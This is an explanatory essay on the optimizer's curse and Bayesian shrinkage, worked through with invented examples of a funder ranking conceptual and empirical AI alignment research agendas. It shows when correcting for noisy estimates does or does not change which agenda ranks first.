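# When correcting for the optimizer's curse changes which research agenda ranks first

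## What is being ranked and what the correction does

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Its researchers pursue many research agendas, or lines of work, which compete for money and people. Progress on an empirical agenda, such as studying the prompts that get a chatbot to ignore its safety training, shows in experiments or measurements. A conceptual agenda, such as developing mathematical theories of how an ideal agent would reason, is justified mainly by argument and yields few intermediate results that anyone can check.

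Funders cannot pay for every research agenda, so they rank them. Open Philanthropy (2025), a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed 21 research areas in a call for technical AI safety proposals. It ranked them coarsely, with a star beside its favorites and a dagger beside the areas that would face a high bar. Other assessors give each agenda a number, which produces a definite first place.

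Whoever made such a list for a funder has probably overestimated the agenda at the top, for a statistical reason unrelated to anyone's enthusiasm. The funder needs to know whether the standard correction should change which agenda they choose or only what they expect from it.

Overestimating the chosen agenda is a different mistake from choosing the wrong one. Suppose the funder picks an agenda with an estimate of 30 that is truly worth 18, while a rival is truly worth 22. The funder has overestimated the pick by 12 but has lost only 4 by picking it. If the rival had been worth 15, the overestimate would still be 12, but the funder would have lost nothing. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) draws this distinction for companies that run a randomized experiment and then adopt the best-performing option. It calls the overestimate the "selective winner's curse" and the loss "regret",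 and finds that methods that do well against one can do poorly against the other.

### The optimizer's curse

The standard account comes from decision analysis, the discipline that advises organizations on choices under uncertainty. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) assumes that every option has a true value. For a research agenda, this is the expected benefit one would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. In practice, decision makers rely on more limited analyses, such as the paper's example of a $50,000 consulting study used in place of one that might cost millions.

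An agenda's true value is its expected benefit, not the benefit it turns out to produce. An agenda with a one-in-ten chance of producing a benefit of 200, and otherwise nothing, has a true value of 20 whether or not it succeeds. A funder who backs it and gets nothing has had bad luck, but may still have estimated its value correctly.

The funder sees the estimate, x, which is the figure that an assessor or panel gives for the true value. The noise, σ, is the standard deviation of the error in that estimate, so it measures how far off the figure typically is. An estimate is unbiased if its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. Smith and Winkler assume that the assessors' estimates are unbiased, and the optimizer's curse still arises.

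*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves the curse in three steps. It compares the agenda with the highest estimate (the pick) to the agenda with the highest true value (the best). The pick's estimate is at least as high as the best's, and its true value is at most as high, so the pick's overestimate (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as the best's. Which agenda is best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the best's overestimate averages zero. The pick's overestimate therefore averages zero or more, and in practice it averages more than zero whenever errors can put the wrong agenda on top.

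An agenda can rank first because it is good or because a chance error raised its estimate, and choosing the top-ranked agenda selects for both.

Smith and Winkler's first case has three options of equal true value, whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. The highest estimate is on average 0.85 standard deviations too high, an excess they call the expected disappointment. It grows with the number of options, but at a decreasing rate, reaching 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten. Muehlhauser (2011), in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, quotes a textbook figure of about two standard deviations for thirty options. If ten agendas each have a true value of 20 and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 10, the funder should expect the highest estimate to be about 35.

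In that case regret is zero, since all ten agendas are worth the same, but disappointment is at its highest. When true values differ, the best option is ranked first more often and disappointment falls, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. A reader, Tim Nieman, noticed that the paper's figures for this case were wrong, and Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected their article, tracing the mistake to an error in the simulation. The table shows some of the figures for three options with equally spaced true values.

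| Gap between neighboring true values (in units of noise) | Expected disappointment as printed in 2006 | Expected disappointment, corrected in 2007 | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the corrected figures, a gap between options as large as the noise removes only about a third of the disappointment. The old figures, which still circulate (Ben-Haim's notes reprint them), make the optimizer's curse look like a problem only for near-ties.

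All of this assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful for research agendas. Two agendas may both look good because the same assessor expects dangerous AI systems to arrive late, leaving time for slow work to produce results. Averaging over more assessors does not remove shared error, meaning error common to all assessors of an agenda or to all agendas of one kind.

Smith and Winkler show the effect with two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the winner's estimate is usually too high. If the errors always coincide, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner's estimate is right on average. An error that shifts every agenda's estimate equally gives none of them an advantage,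 but an error that affects only the conceptual agendas moves them relative to the rest.

Others also reached much the same result by different routes. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) recalls that he and two colleagues published an overlapping analysis in 2007 without knowing of Smith and Winkler's. He credits Smith and Winkler with the better paper and the name. He thinks the curse is in the inflated forecast, not the decision, but others dispute this.

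### Pulling estimates toward the prior

The remedy Smith and Winkler propose, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", requires a prior, which is the distribution of true values expected among comparable agendas before anyone assesses this one. The list itself does not supply it. In the simplest version, the normal model, true values and errors both follow bell curves, and two numbers describe the prior: its mean, m, and its standard deviation, τ.

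The corrected estimate is the expected true value given both the estimate and the prior:

corrected estimate = m + w(x − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The correction, called shrinkage, moves each estimate part of the way toward the prior mean. The weight w is the fraction of the estimate's original distance from the prior mean that remains after the correction.

The correction weights the estimate and the prior in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the square of the spread. The estimate has precision 1/σ² and the prior 1/τ², so the estimate's weight is its share of the total precision, τ²/(τ² + σ²).

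With a prior mean of 20 and a spread of 10, the correction to an agenda's estimate of 40 depends on the noise. If the noise is 5, the weight is 100/125, or 0.8, and the corrected estimate is 36. If the noise is 10, the weight is 0.5 and the corrected estimate is 30. If the noise is 20, the weight is 0.2 and the corrected estimate is 24. The same estimate of 40 can therefore indicate an outstanding agenda or one slightly better than average. Vaeth (2025) shows that noisier estimates end up closer to the prior mean under any symmetric log-concave prior, not just with exact bell curves. Log-concavity requires a single peak and tails that thin out at least exponentially.

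The correction removes the disappointment because it replaces an agenda's estimate with the average true value of all agendas that might receive that estimate. Among agendas given an estimate of 40 with noise of 10, about 8% are truly worth more than 40, and the assessor has underrated them. The assessor has overrated the rest, which are more numerous because the prior contains far more ordinary agendas than outstanding ones. The average true value across the group is 30, which is the corrected estimate.

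The funder chooses an agenda by looking at the estimates, which the corrected estimate already takes into account. The choice therefore gives no further information about the error, and whichever agenda wins, its true value will on average equal its corrected estimate. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) works through the algebra. The raw estimate is right on average for an agenda whose true value is held fixed, but the funder knows the estimates and not the true values, so the winner's raw estimate is not guaranteed to be right on average.

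The formula contains no term for the number of agendas on the list, even though the curse gets worse as the list gets longer. Senn (2008), in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*, tested whether it needs one by simulation, with drugs in place of agendas. He drew ten true values from a prior, added errors with a variance four times that of the prior, and repeated this a thousand times. In half the runs he kept one drug at random, and in the other half he kept the drug with the highest estimate. He then fitted a line of true value against estimate for each group, with the slope as the weight. The formula gives a weight of 0.2, and Senn found 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. So a winner needs the same weight as any other drug, even though its estimate is on average much further from the mean.

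The length of the list still matters, because the highest estimate on a longer list tends to be higher and so gets a larger correction. With a prior mean of 20 and both τ and σ at 10, the best of three estimates averages about 32, and the formula subtracts 6. The best of ten averages about 42, and the formula subtracts 11.

### What the correction depends on

The guarantee holds only if the prior is right. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the proof averages over true values twice, once with the funder's prior and once with the real distribution, and treats the two as the same. Suppose the funder in the last example believes that true values have a spread of 20 when it is really 10. The weight is then 0.8 instead of 0.5, and the best of ten estimates shrinks from 42 only to about 37. Agendas with such estimates are worth about 31 on average, so more than half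 of the overestimate remains. A funder who uses a very wide prior to express near-total ignorance hardly corrects at all.

Senn found a related weakness. When he let the ten true values cluster, as they would for drugs with similar chemical structures, the lines for winners and random picks no longer matched. Alignment agendas plausibly cluster too. Ben-Haim objects to the whole method by asking where the distributions are supposed to come from. That is a fair question, and it is harder to answer for research agendas than for drugs because hardly anyone ever learns an agenda's true value.

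A funder can correct the winner's forecast without a prior by ranking the agendas on one panel's estimates and taking the forecast for the winner from a second, independent panel. The second panel's errors played no part in the choice, so its estimate for the winner is right on average. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* notes that the choice then rests on only part of the information. The method also does not help if the two panels share an error, and it leaves the first panel's ranking unchanged, however noisy some of the estimates are. Shrinkage adjusts the estimate for every agenda before the funder chooses, so it can affect the choice.

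### Two agendas

In an invented example of how shrinkage affects a ranking, a funder compares two agendas by their expected benefit, in arbitrary units, for the same amount of money. Assessors estimate the benefit at 60 for Agenda A, which is conceptual, and 50 for Agenda B, which is empirical. The funder applies the same prior to both, with mean 20 and spread 10, based on experience with comparable agendas.

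A ranks first by estimate, but both estimates are far above the prior mean, A's 60 by four spreads and B's 50 by three. If the normal prior is right, a true value of 60 or more should turn up about once in 30,000 agendas. The funder therefore already has reason to think that much of A's lead over the ordinary agenda is error, and a weaker reason to think the same of B. Both corrected estimates will be lower than the originals. Which of them will be higher depends on how noisy each original estimate is, which the example has not yet specified.

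## Equal noise: when the order stands

If the assessors are equally unsure about both agendas, so that the same σ applies to A and B, A stays in first place and the correction changes only how much benefit the funder should expect from it. Some writers treat this as the normal case. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman distinguishes picking the best decision for each group of cases from estimating the value of the whole plan that includes those decisions, and says the curse arises in the second task.

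Rohin Shah, a research scientist on a safety team at Google's DeepMind, made a similar point in a comment on the forum LessWrong. In what he called the standard setting, the curse changes the estimated value of the option someone chooses, but not which option they choose. He concluded that the curse is an argument against people who announce the expected value of their favorite option without adjusting it, but not against people who use expected values to make decisions.

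Another reader replied that this holds only if the evidence for every option is equally robust. More robust evidence here justifies moving further from the prior, which in the normal model means that it has less noise. The reader added that evidence often differs in robustness, and that a proper correction then systematically favors the options with more robust evidence. Shah agreed, but said that people who cited the curse had rarely made that argument.

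So the two of them disagreed only about which setting to call standard. But equal noise preserves the order only if the agendas also share a prior and the funder knows how large the noise is.

### Why the order survives

With one prior and one σ, every estimate goes through the same formula, m + w(x − m), with the same m and the same w. Subtracting B's corrected estimate from A's cancels the prior mean:

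A's corrected estimate − B's corrected estimate = w × (A's estimate − B's estimate)

Unless the prior has no spread, the weight w is positive, so the agenda with the higher estimate also has the higher corrected estimate. On a graph of corrected estimate against original estimate, all the agendas lie on one rising straight line. Shrinkage makes the line less steep, which brings the corrected estimates closer together without changing their order.

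In the funder's example, the prior has a mean of 20 and a spread of 10. Suppose the noise is 10 for every agenda, and there is a third agenda, C, with an estimate of 30. The weight is 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5, so the correction halves each estimate's distance from 20. A falls from 60 to 40, B from 50 to 35 and C from 30 to 25. A's lead over B shrinks from 10 to 5, but A still ranks first.

The funder can still be wrong about A. After the correction, the true value of each agenda has a remaining standard deviation of about 7, and the difference between A and B has a standard deviation of about 10. A's estimated lead of 5 is half of that, which gives A about a 69% chance of being the better agenda.

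The funder also doesn't have to settle on a prior to know which agenda ranks first. A pessimist who sets the prior mean at 0 gets 30, 25 and 15 for the three agendas. Someone who keeps the mean at 20 but thinks the agendas hardly differ, and so sets the prior's spread at 5, gets 28, 26 and 22. These people disagree a good deal about what A is worth, but they would all fund it ahead of B.

The prior does not even have to be a bell curve. If the errors are normal with one known σ, the corrected estimate rises with the estimate whatever shape the prior has. To see why, compare what the funder should believe after an estimate of 60 with what they should believe after an estimate of 50. The chance that an agenda with true value v gets an estimate x is proportional to exp(−(x − v)²/2σ²). Dividing this expression at x = 60 by the same expression at x = 50 gives

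exp((10v − 550)/σ²)

This ratio grows with v, so raising the estimate from 50 to 60 multiplies the probability of high true values by more than that of low ones. This raises the average true value, which is the corrected estimate. The same argument works for any two estimates unless the prior puts all its probability on a single value. Every corrected estimate then equals that value.

As the estimate rises, the corrected estimate rises at a rate equal to the variance of the true value given the estimate, divided by σ². A variance cannot be negative, so the corrected estimate never falls as the estimate rises. In the example, that variance is 50 and σ² is 100, so the rate is 0.5, the same as the weight.

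The shape of the prior can change the corrected values a lot without changing their order. Suppose nine agendas in ten are worth nothing and the tenth is worth 50, and let the noise be 20. An estimate of 30 then corrects to about 9, one of 50 to about 36 and one of 60 to about 45. The order is the same, but the gap between the first two has grown from 20 to 27, which can't happen in the normal model.

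The errors don't have to be normal either. The proof requires only that a higher estimate always shifts the odds toward the higher of any two true values, which is called the monotone likelihood ratio property. This holds if the error distribution is log-concave, the same condition that Vaeth places on priors.

### What equal noise still changes

A funder who must pick exactly one of the three agendas could skip the correction. Most funders can also fund none of them, so the size of the figures matters.

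Suppose the funder sets a bar of 45, because spending the same money outside alignment would reliably produce a benefit of 45. A and B both pass on their original estimates of 60 and 50, but neither passes on the corrected estimates of 40 and 35. The funder would therefore spend the whole budget outside alignment, even though the correction did not change the ranking.

This depends on where the bar comes from. If the funder took 45 from last year's weakest successful proposal, and that figure was the same kind of estimate with the same noise, the bar needs correcting too. It falls to 32.5, and A and B still pass. Correcting the candidates but not an equally inflated bar would make the test too strict, which is an easy mistake if the bar is an old number that nobody thinks of as an estimate.

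Differences in cost can reverse the order even when the noise in total benefit is equal. The example assumes that each agenda receives the same amount of money. Suppose instead that A costs $9 million and C costs $5 million, while the estimates of total benefit, the prior and the noise stay the same. The original estimates put A at 6.7 units of benefit per million dollars and C at 6, while the corrected estimates put A at 4.4 and C at 5. A still ranks above C by total benefit, but a funder who ranks by benefit per dollar would switch from A to C after the correction. For the order to stand, the noise has to be equal in the quantity that the funder ranks by, and dividing by different costs makes it unequal.

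### Different prior means

Suppose the noise is again 10 for both agendas, at equal cost, but the funder believes that conceptual agendas are generally worth less than empirical ones. The funder gives A a prior mean of 0 and leaves B's at 20, with a spread of 10 for each. A's corrected estimate is now 0 + 0.5 × 60, or 30. B's stays at 35, so B ranks first.

The prior means no longer cancel when the funder subtracts one corrected estimate from the other:

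A's corrected estimate − B's corrected estimate = w × (A's estimate − B's estimate) + (1 − w) × (A's prior mean − B's prior mean)

Here the first term, from A's lead in the estimates, is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The second, from A's lower prior mean, is 0.5 × −20 = −10, so A ends up 5 behind.

Even when both agendas have the same noise, the amount of noise affects how large a handicap is needed to reverse their order. The handicap must exceed A's lead multiplied by τ²/σ². With a lead of 10 and τ = 10, it must exceed 40 if the noise is 5, 10 if the noise is 10, and 2.5 if the noise is 20. When all the estimates are poor, a small difference of opinion about the two kinds of agenda can determine which one the funder picks.

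The optimizer's curse contributes little to this reversal. A's estimate is no less reliable than B's, and the funder prefers B because of a belief they held before seeing either estimate. The new order is only as trustworthy as the evidence for separate prior means, and a funder who dislikes conceptual work could use the formula to present that dislike as a statistical correction.

Different prior spreads can also reverse the order. If both means are 20 but the true values of empirical agendas have a spread of 20 instead of 10, B's weight rises to 0.8. B's corrected estimate is then 44, ahead of A's 40. A high estimate is more believable for an empirical agenda in this case because high true values are more common among empirical agendas.

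### Noise that is occasionally huge

The second way the order can change is less obvious, because it can happen even when both agendas have the same prior and the same risk of error. Suppose nine assessments in ten are careful, with noise of 5. The tenth contains a serious mistake, such as a false assumption early in a long argument, and has noise of 50. Nobody can tell from the finished assessment which kind it is. Both agendas have the original prior, with a mean of 20 and a spread of 10.

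If the funder knew which kind of assessment they had, they could use the usual formula. A careful assessment gets a weight of 100/125, or 0.8, so an estimate of 50 becomes 44 and one of 60 becomes 52. A flawed assessment gets a weight of 100/2,600, or about 0.04, so the same estimates become 21.2 and 21.5, barely above the prior mean.

The funder does not know whether an assessment is careful or flawed, so they have to judge how likely each is, and the estimate itself helps them do so. Careful estimates have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of √125, or about 11. Flawed ones have the same mean but a standard deviation of √2,600, or about 51. An estimate of 50 is therefore 2.7 standard deviations above the mean for careful assessments and 0.6 for flawed ones.

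Out of 100,000 assessments, roughly 88 would be careful ones that land within half a unit of 50, and 66 would be flawed ones that land there. So an estimate of 50 has about a 57% chance of being careful. Its corrected estimate is the average of the two cases:

0.57 × 44 + 0.43 × 21.2 ≈ 34

Within half a unit of 60, the same 100,000 assessments would include only about 5 careful ones and 58 flawed ones. The chance that the assessment is careful falls to about 8%:

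0.08 × 52 + 0.92 × 21.5 ≈ 24

B, with the lower estimate, is now ahead by 10. The table gives the same calculation for other estimates.

| Estimate | Chance that the assessment is careful | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97% | 27.7 |
| 40 | 90% | 34.5 |
| 45 | 79% | 36.0 |
| 50 | 57% | 34.2 |
| 60 | 8% | 24.1 |
| 70 | 0.3% | 22.0 |

Up to about 45, agendas with higher estimates are worth more on average. Above that, a higher estimate is mostly evidence of an error in the assessment, so an agenda estimated at 70 is worth less on average than one estimated at 30.

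A would win by 52 to 44 if the funder knew that both assessments were careful, and would win narrowly if the funder knew that both were flawed. A loses only because its assessment is much more likely than the other to be flawed. If there is time for one more check before the decision, the funder should look for a mistake in A's assessment, since confirming that the work was careful would put A well ahead again.

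A funder who looked only at the standard deviation of the noise, about 16.5 across careful and flawed assessments together, would miss the problem. Putting that figure into the normal formula gives about 31 for A and 28 for B, which keeps A in first place. The general proof does not apply here because the mixture of small and huge errors is not normal and lacks the monotone likelihood ratio property. Under this mixture, a very high estimate is weaker evidence of a high true value than a moderately high one.

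The reversal depends on how common serious mistakes are. If one assessment in a hundred contains one, instead of one in ten, B still ranks first, by about 43 to 37. If only one in a thousand does, A ranks first again, by about 49 to 44. A rate of one in a hundred does not seem high for assessments of speculative research, though nobody has measured it. The reversal also depends on the normal prior, which makes true values near 60 so rare that a mistake is the more likely explanation for A's estimate. A prior that allowed for more outstanding agendas would make that estimate easier to believe.

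### Why the top performer may not be the best

Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, found the same pattern in a model where an agent's success depends on ability and on how strongly early results feed into later ones, as when a song that is already popular gets more airplay. Ability varies little between agents, while the strength of the feedback varies a lot. Where feedback is strong, a little early luck can grow into enormous success. The very top performers therefore tend to come from the settings with the strongest feedback. They need not have the highest expected ability, which in this model belongs to agents somewhat below them.

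In a much simpler, invented version, each musician releases ten songs. Half of the musicians are more able and have a 60% chance of a hit, while the other half have a 50% chance. For some musicians, each song succeeds or fails independently. For an equal number, feedback is so strong that the other nine songs always have the same result as the first. A musician with nine hits must belong to the independent group, where such a record is hard to achieve by luck, and has about an 80% chance of being one of the more able. A musician with ten hits almost certainly belongs to the feedback group, where ten hits are no more evidence of ability than one, and so has only about a 55% chance of being one of the more able.

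*A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes an analysis by Liu of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard 100 chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single. This pattern fits the model, although a later chart position is itself partly luck and only a rough measure of ability.

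The paper contrasts this result with an earlier model by the organization theorist James March, in which firms compete to come first and the winners tend to be those that took the most risk. In that model, expected merit levels off near the top, so first place would be nearly useless as a sign of merit, but there would be no reason to prefer the runner-up. The order reverses only if expected merit falls as performance rises, as it does in Denrell and Liu's model and in the example of the flawed assessments.

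An assessor's estimate of an agenda need not involve any feedback. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, is closer to the funder's problem because performance in its model is just skill plus noise. It shows that as selection continues, the average skill of the survivors can rise and then fall. The flawed assessments have a similar effect when a funder raises its bar. If the funder accepts every agenda with an estimate above 35, the accepted agendas are truly worth about 32 on average. Raising the bar to 50 lowers that average to about 25, because most of the agendas that pass the higher bar have a flawed assessment.

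A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, connected Denrell and Liu's paper to the optimizer's curse. The commenter argued that if the reliability of assessments varies enough between options, the curse can make people predictably choose the wrong one. The commenter's example compared AI safety research, whose value is very uncertain, with giving poor people cash, whose short-term benefits are much less uncertain. Unlike in the flawed assessments, the funder in this example already knows which estimate is noisier, and can give each its own weight without inferring the noise from the estimate.

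## Unequal noise: how the order reverses

When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction gives each agenda its own weight, and a noisier estimate may fall below one that started lower. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman describes Smith and Winkler's problem as a choice among many options with different levels of uncertainty, and his own paper's problem as a large number of yes-or-no decisions. This difference may be why he says the curse affects only the forecast.

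### A test for two agendas

Suppose that A and B share a prior, that both estimates are above its mean, and that A's estimate is the higher one. Write σ_A and σ_B for the noise in the two estimates. The corrected estimates are

A: m + (x_A − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ_A²)

B: m + (x_B − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ_B²)

B overtakes A when the second line is larger than the first. The prior mean m at the front of both lines cancels, and so does the τ² on top of each fraction. Rearranging what remains gives the test. A loses first place when

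(x_A − m)/(x_B − m) < (τ² + σ_A²)/(τ² + σ_B²)

The left side is A's lead, measured as how far A's estimate is above an ordinary agenda's, divided by how far B's is.

The right side compares how widely the two kinds of estimate vary. Estimates vary across agendas because the agendas differ in true value, which contributes τ², and because assessors make errors, which contributes σ². So τ² + σ_A² is the variance the funder would see across many agendas assessed with as much noise as A, and τ² + σ_B² is the same for B. With equal noise, the right side is 1 and the left side is more than 1, so A always ranks first.

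*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) derives the same ratio for employers and universities that can judge some groups of applicants more precisely than others. In its model, the best selection rule sets a separate cutoff for each group, and the ratio is between the two cutoffs' distances from the mean.

When A's estimate is noisier than B's, the right side lies between 1 and σ_A²/σ_B². It is close to 1 when true values vary much more than the errors do, and close to σ_A²/σ_B² when they vary much less. So if σ_A is twice σ_B and A's estimate is more than four times as far above the mean as B's, A still ranks first after the correction, whatever the spread of the prior.

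For the order to reverse, the noise has to be unequal and also large compared with the real differences between agendas. With a noise of 4 for A and 2 for B, and a prior spread of 10, the right side is 116/104, or about 1.1. The estimates of 60 and 50 give a left side of 40/30, or about 1.3, so A stays first, by about 54 to 49.

### How noisy A has to be

If the noise is instead 20 for A and 10 for B, with the prior mean still 20 and its spread still 10, the right side becomes 500/200, or 2.5, which is well above 1.3. A's weight is 0.2, so its estimate shrinks from 40 points above the prior mean to 8, falling from 60 to 28. B's corrected estimate is still 35, so B now ranks first.

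The table holds B at an estimate of 50 with a noise of 10, and varies the noise in A's estimate.

| A's noise | A's weight | A's corrected estimate (B's is 35) | Estimate A would need to tie with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 52 | 39 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 40 | 50 |
| 12.9 | 0.375 | 35 | 60 |
| 15 | 0.31 | 32 | 69 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 28 | 95 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 24 | 170 |

A loses first place once its noise exceeds about 12.9, less than a third more than B's. That is a small difference for a funding decision to depend on, and whether conceptual estimates really are that much noisier is an empirical question. The values in the last column rise steeply because the required distance from the mean grows with the variance of the noise, not its standard deviation. At a noise of 20, A would need an estimate of 95 to match an empirical agenda estimated at 50.

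The funder should not be very confident in the new order. After the correction, B's expected benefit is 7 units higher than A's, but A's true value still has a standard deviation of about 9 and B's of about 7, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 11. This gives B roughly a 73% chance of being the better agenda.

When the noise was equal, the funder could rank the agendas without settling on a prior. With unequal noise, the ranking depends on the prior, though in this example B stays ahead under a wide range of priors. With the spread kept at 10, B leads for any prior mean below about 43. With the mean kept at 20, B leads for any spread below about 28. Someone who thinks that true values of 60 are common among alignment agendas would correct the estimates only a little and could reasonably stick with A.

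### Estimates below the prior mean

The correction can favor speculative work, because it raises a noisy estimate that is below the prior mean. Suppose the assessors put a conceptual agenda at 10, with a noise of 20, and an empirical one at 12, with a noise of 10. The corrected estimates are 18 and 16. The conceptual agenda now ranks above the empirical one because the assessors have learned so little about it that the best guess is still close to an ordinary agenda, whereas they have better evidence that the empirical agenda is poor.

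If one estimate is above the mean and the other is below it, shrinkage cannot reverse their order, however noisy they are, because it never moves an estimate past the mean.

Emelianov and colleagues prove the general version for two groups with the same normal distribution of true quality. A selector who ranks by raw estimates takes too many candidates from the noisier group when accepting fewer than half of all candidates, and too few when accepting more than half. So a funder picking two or three agendas from a long list should rank conceptual ones lower than their raw estimates would, while a laboratory deciding which tenth of its projects to close should rank them higher.

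Suppose the running example had 10,000 conceptual agendas with a noise of 20 and 10,000 empirical ones with a noise of 10, all from the same prior. About 900 conceptual agendas would receive an estimate above 50, compared with only about 170 empirical ones. The correction lowers an estimate of 50 for an empirical agenda to 35. The same 170 empirical agendas would have corrected estimates above 35, along with only about 4 conceptual ones.

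The two kinds are equally good, and about 670 agendas of each kind are truly worth more than 35. But the assessments are too rough to pick out the 670 conceptual ones, and money spent on the conceptual agendas with the highest estimates would go mostly to those with large errors in their favor.

### Grounded and speculative options

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated the effect using charitable programs instead of research agendas. Each program's true value, in lives saved per million dollars, came from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The evaluator saw that value plus an error.

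In the first simulation, all 30 programs were "grounded", with errors that had a standard deviation of 50. The top program's estimate was typically about 50 lives too high, but the evaluator still picked the truly best program slightly more than half the time. When the pick was wrong, it was usually among the best three. Because the noise was equal across programs, titotal still advised backing the one with the highest estimate.

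The second simulation had 15 grounded programs and 15 "speculative" ones. Both kinds drew their true values from the same distribution, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as wide, with a standard deviation of 200. In each of 10,000 runs, an evaluator compared the grounded program with the highest estimate to the speculative program with the highest estimate, and chose whichever estimate was higher. The evaluator chose the speculative program 93% of the time. In about 70% of runs, the program the evaluator passed over was truly better.

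Always backing the top grounded program saved nearly twice as many lives as always backing the top speculative one. The normal model gives the same result without a simulation. In that model, the highest of 15 grounded estimates averages about 194 lives, while the program's true value averages about 155. For speculative programs, the corresponding figures are about 388 and 78.

titotal then applied Smith and Winkler's correction. The weight is 0.8 for a grounded program and 0.2 for a speculative one, so with a prior mean of zero a speculative estimate has to be four times as high to tie. The evaluator now picked the grounded program 90% of the time and chose correctly 75% of the time.

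Ranking by corrected estimates also saved more lives than ignoring every speculative program, because a speculative estimate is occasionally high enough to deserve first place. By a rough calculation from the same model, though, the gain is only a percent or two.

### If the two kinds are not equally good

That last result should not be generalized far, because titotal's model assumes that both kinds have the same distribution of true values. In the post, titotal warns about this assumption and gives the example of buying an Xbox. A buyer can be certain that the purchase will save no lives, but that certainty does not make it a better use of money than malaria vaccines.

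If speculative programs saved on average about 78 more lives than grounded ones, the top program of each kind would be equally good. That difference is less than one standard deviation of the true values. The running example is even more fragile, since raising the prior mean for conceptual agendas from 20 to about 29, while leaving it at 20 for empirical ones, puts A level with B again. A's corrected estimate consists mostly of the prior, so it changes by most of any change in the prior mean. The spread of true values also matters. titotal notes that if one kind is twice as uncertain but its true values are also twice as spread out, both kinds get the same weight.

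So whoever uses unequal noise to demote a conceptual agenda is also relying on a claim that conceptual agendas are no better on average.

A funder who suspects that the noise differs but cannot say by how much can use a cruder rule and accept the same fraction of each kind of agenda. Noise is roughly equal within a kind, so the raw ranking is sound there. Emelianov and colleagues prove that in their model this rule selects better candidates on average than a single raw ranking, for any acceptance rate except exactly half, where the two rules coincide. It corrects only part of the error. In the running example, the conceptual bar would be about 1.6 times as far above the mean as the empirical one, compared with 2.5 times under the full correction. The rule also requires a budget for more than one agenda.

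They tested the rule on the results of 384,977 candidates in a 2009 Indian university entrance exam, treating the real grades as true quality and adding artificial errors. When the errors were much larger for women than for men, equal acceptance rates raised the average grade of a small selected group by up to about 30%. When the errors were similar, equal rates lowered it by about 2%, because more men in this dataset had very high grades, contrary to the assumption of equal true values.

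### A dispute over existential risks

titotal, in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (2026), made a similar comparison for threats to humanity's survival. The model had 50 grounded and 50 speculative threats, with true probabilities following a power law, so that a threat at least ten times as dangerous was a tenth as common. Errors multiplied or divided the true probability, typically by a factor of 10 for the grounded threats and 100 for the speculative ones. In the median case the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, while the top grounded threat was really 4 times as dangerous as the speculative one.

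titotal compared this with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI poses about 100 times the existential risk of nuclear war. If Ord also thought the AI figure much less certain, titotal argued, he could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the larger threat.

Readers objected to the model's inputs. One pointed out that the true probabilities in the main model covered only about two orders of magnitude while the errors covered about eight, and thought this choice fully explained the results. In terms of the reversal test, the objection is that τ is too small and σ too large. titotal replied with a run that had more varied threats and smaller errors, in which the top threat was still typically overestimated more than a hundredfold. But overestimating a threat doesn't necessarily change the ranking, and that run did not separate grounded from speculative threats, so it doesn't show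 whether their order would still reverse.

Another reader objected that the model contains almost no threats that are actually likely and no process by which evidence changes anyone's estimate. This objection seems stronger to me. If researchers have spent years checking the arguments about a threat, their estimate may have much less error than a first guess. Even with a correct ranking of threats, a funder could not rank the research agendas that address them without also knowing how much difference the money would make.

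### Searching where the high estimates are

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum described how noisier estimates can put a worse option first, and how this can happen more often when there are more options. In the contributor's example, every option in one class is truly worth 5, and its estimate has noise with a standard deviation of 1. Every option in another class is worth 4, with a standard deviation of 2. An option from the worse class is almost three times as likely to get an estimate above 7, and more than 16 times as likely to get one above 8. The worse class ranks first about a third of the time with one option from each class, and about two-thirds of the time with ten from each.

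An evaluator who sees that the highest estimates come from the noisy class may look for more options of that kind. The contributor argued that this makes the problem worse, because each additional option is another chance for a large error.

The same mistake is easy to make in the running example. The table shows the average result when a funder picks the highest estimate among 10 or 20 agendas of one kind. The noise is again 20 for conceptual agendas and 10 for empirical ones.

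| Agendas examined | Highest estimate | True value of that agenda |
|---|---|---|
| 10 conceptual | 54 | 27 |
| 20 conceptual | 62 | 28 |
| 10 empirical | 42 | 31 |
| 20 empirical | 46 | 33 |

Doubling the number of agendas examined raises the true value of the top-ranked empirical agenda by 2.3 on average, but that of the top-ranked conceptual one by only about 1.5. Searching more conceptual agendas still looks more worthwhile, because the top conceptual estimate rises by about 7 and the top empirical one by about 5. The funder would have to examine about 80 conceptual agendas for the top-ranked one to be as good, on average, as the top-ranked of 10 empirical agendas.

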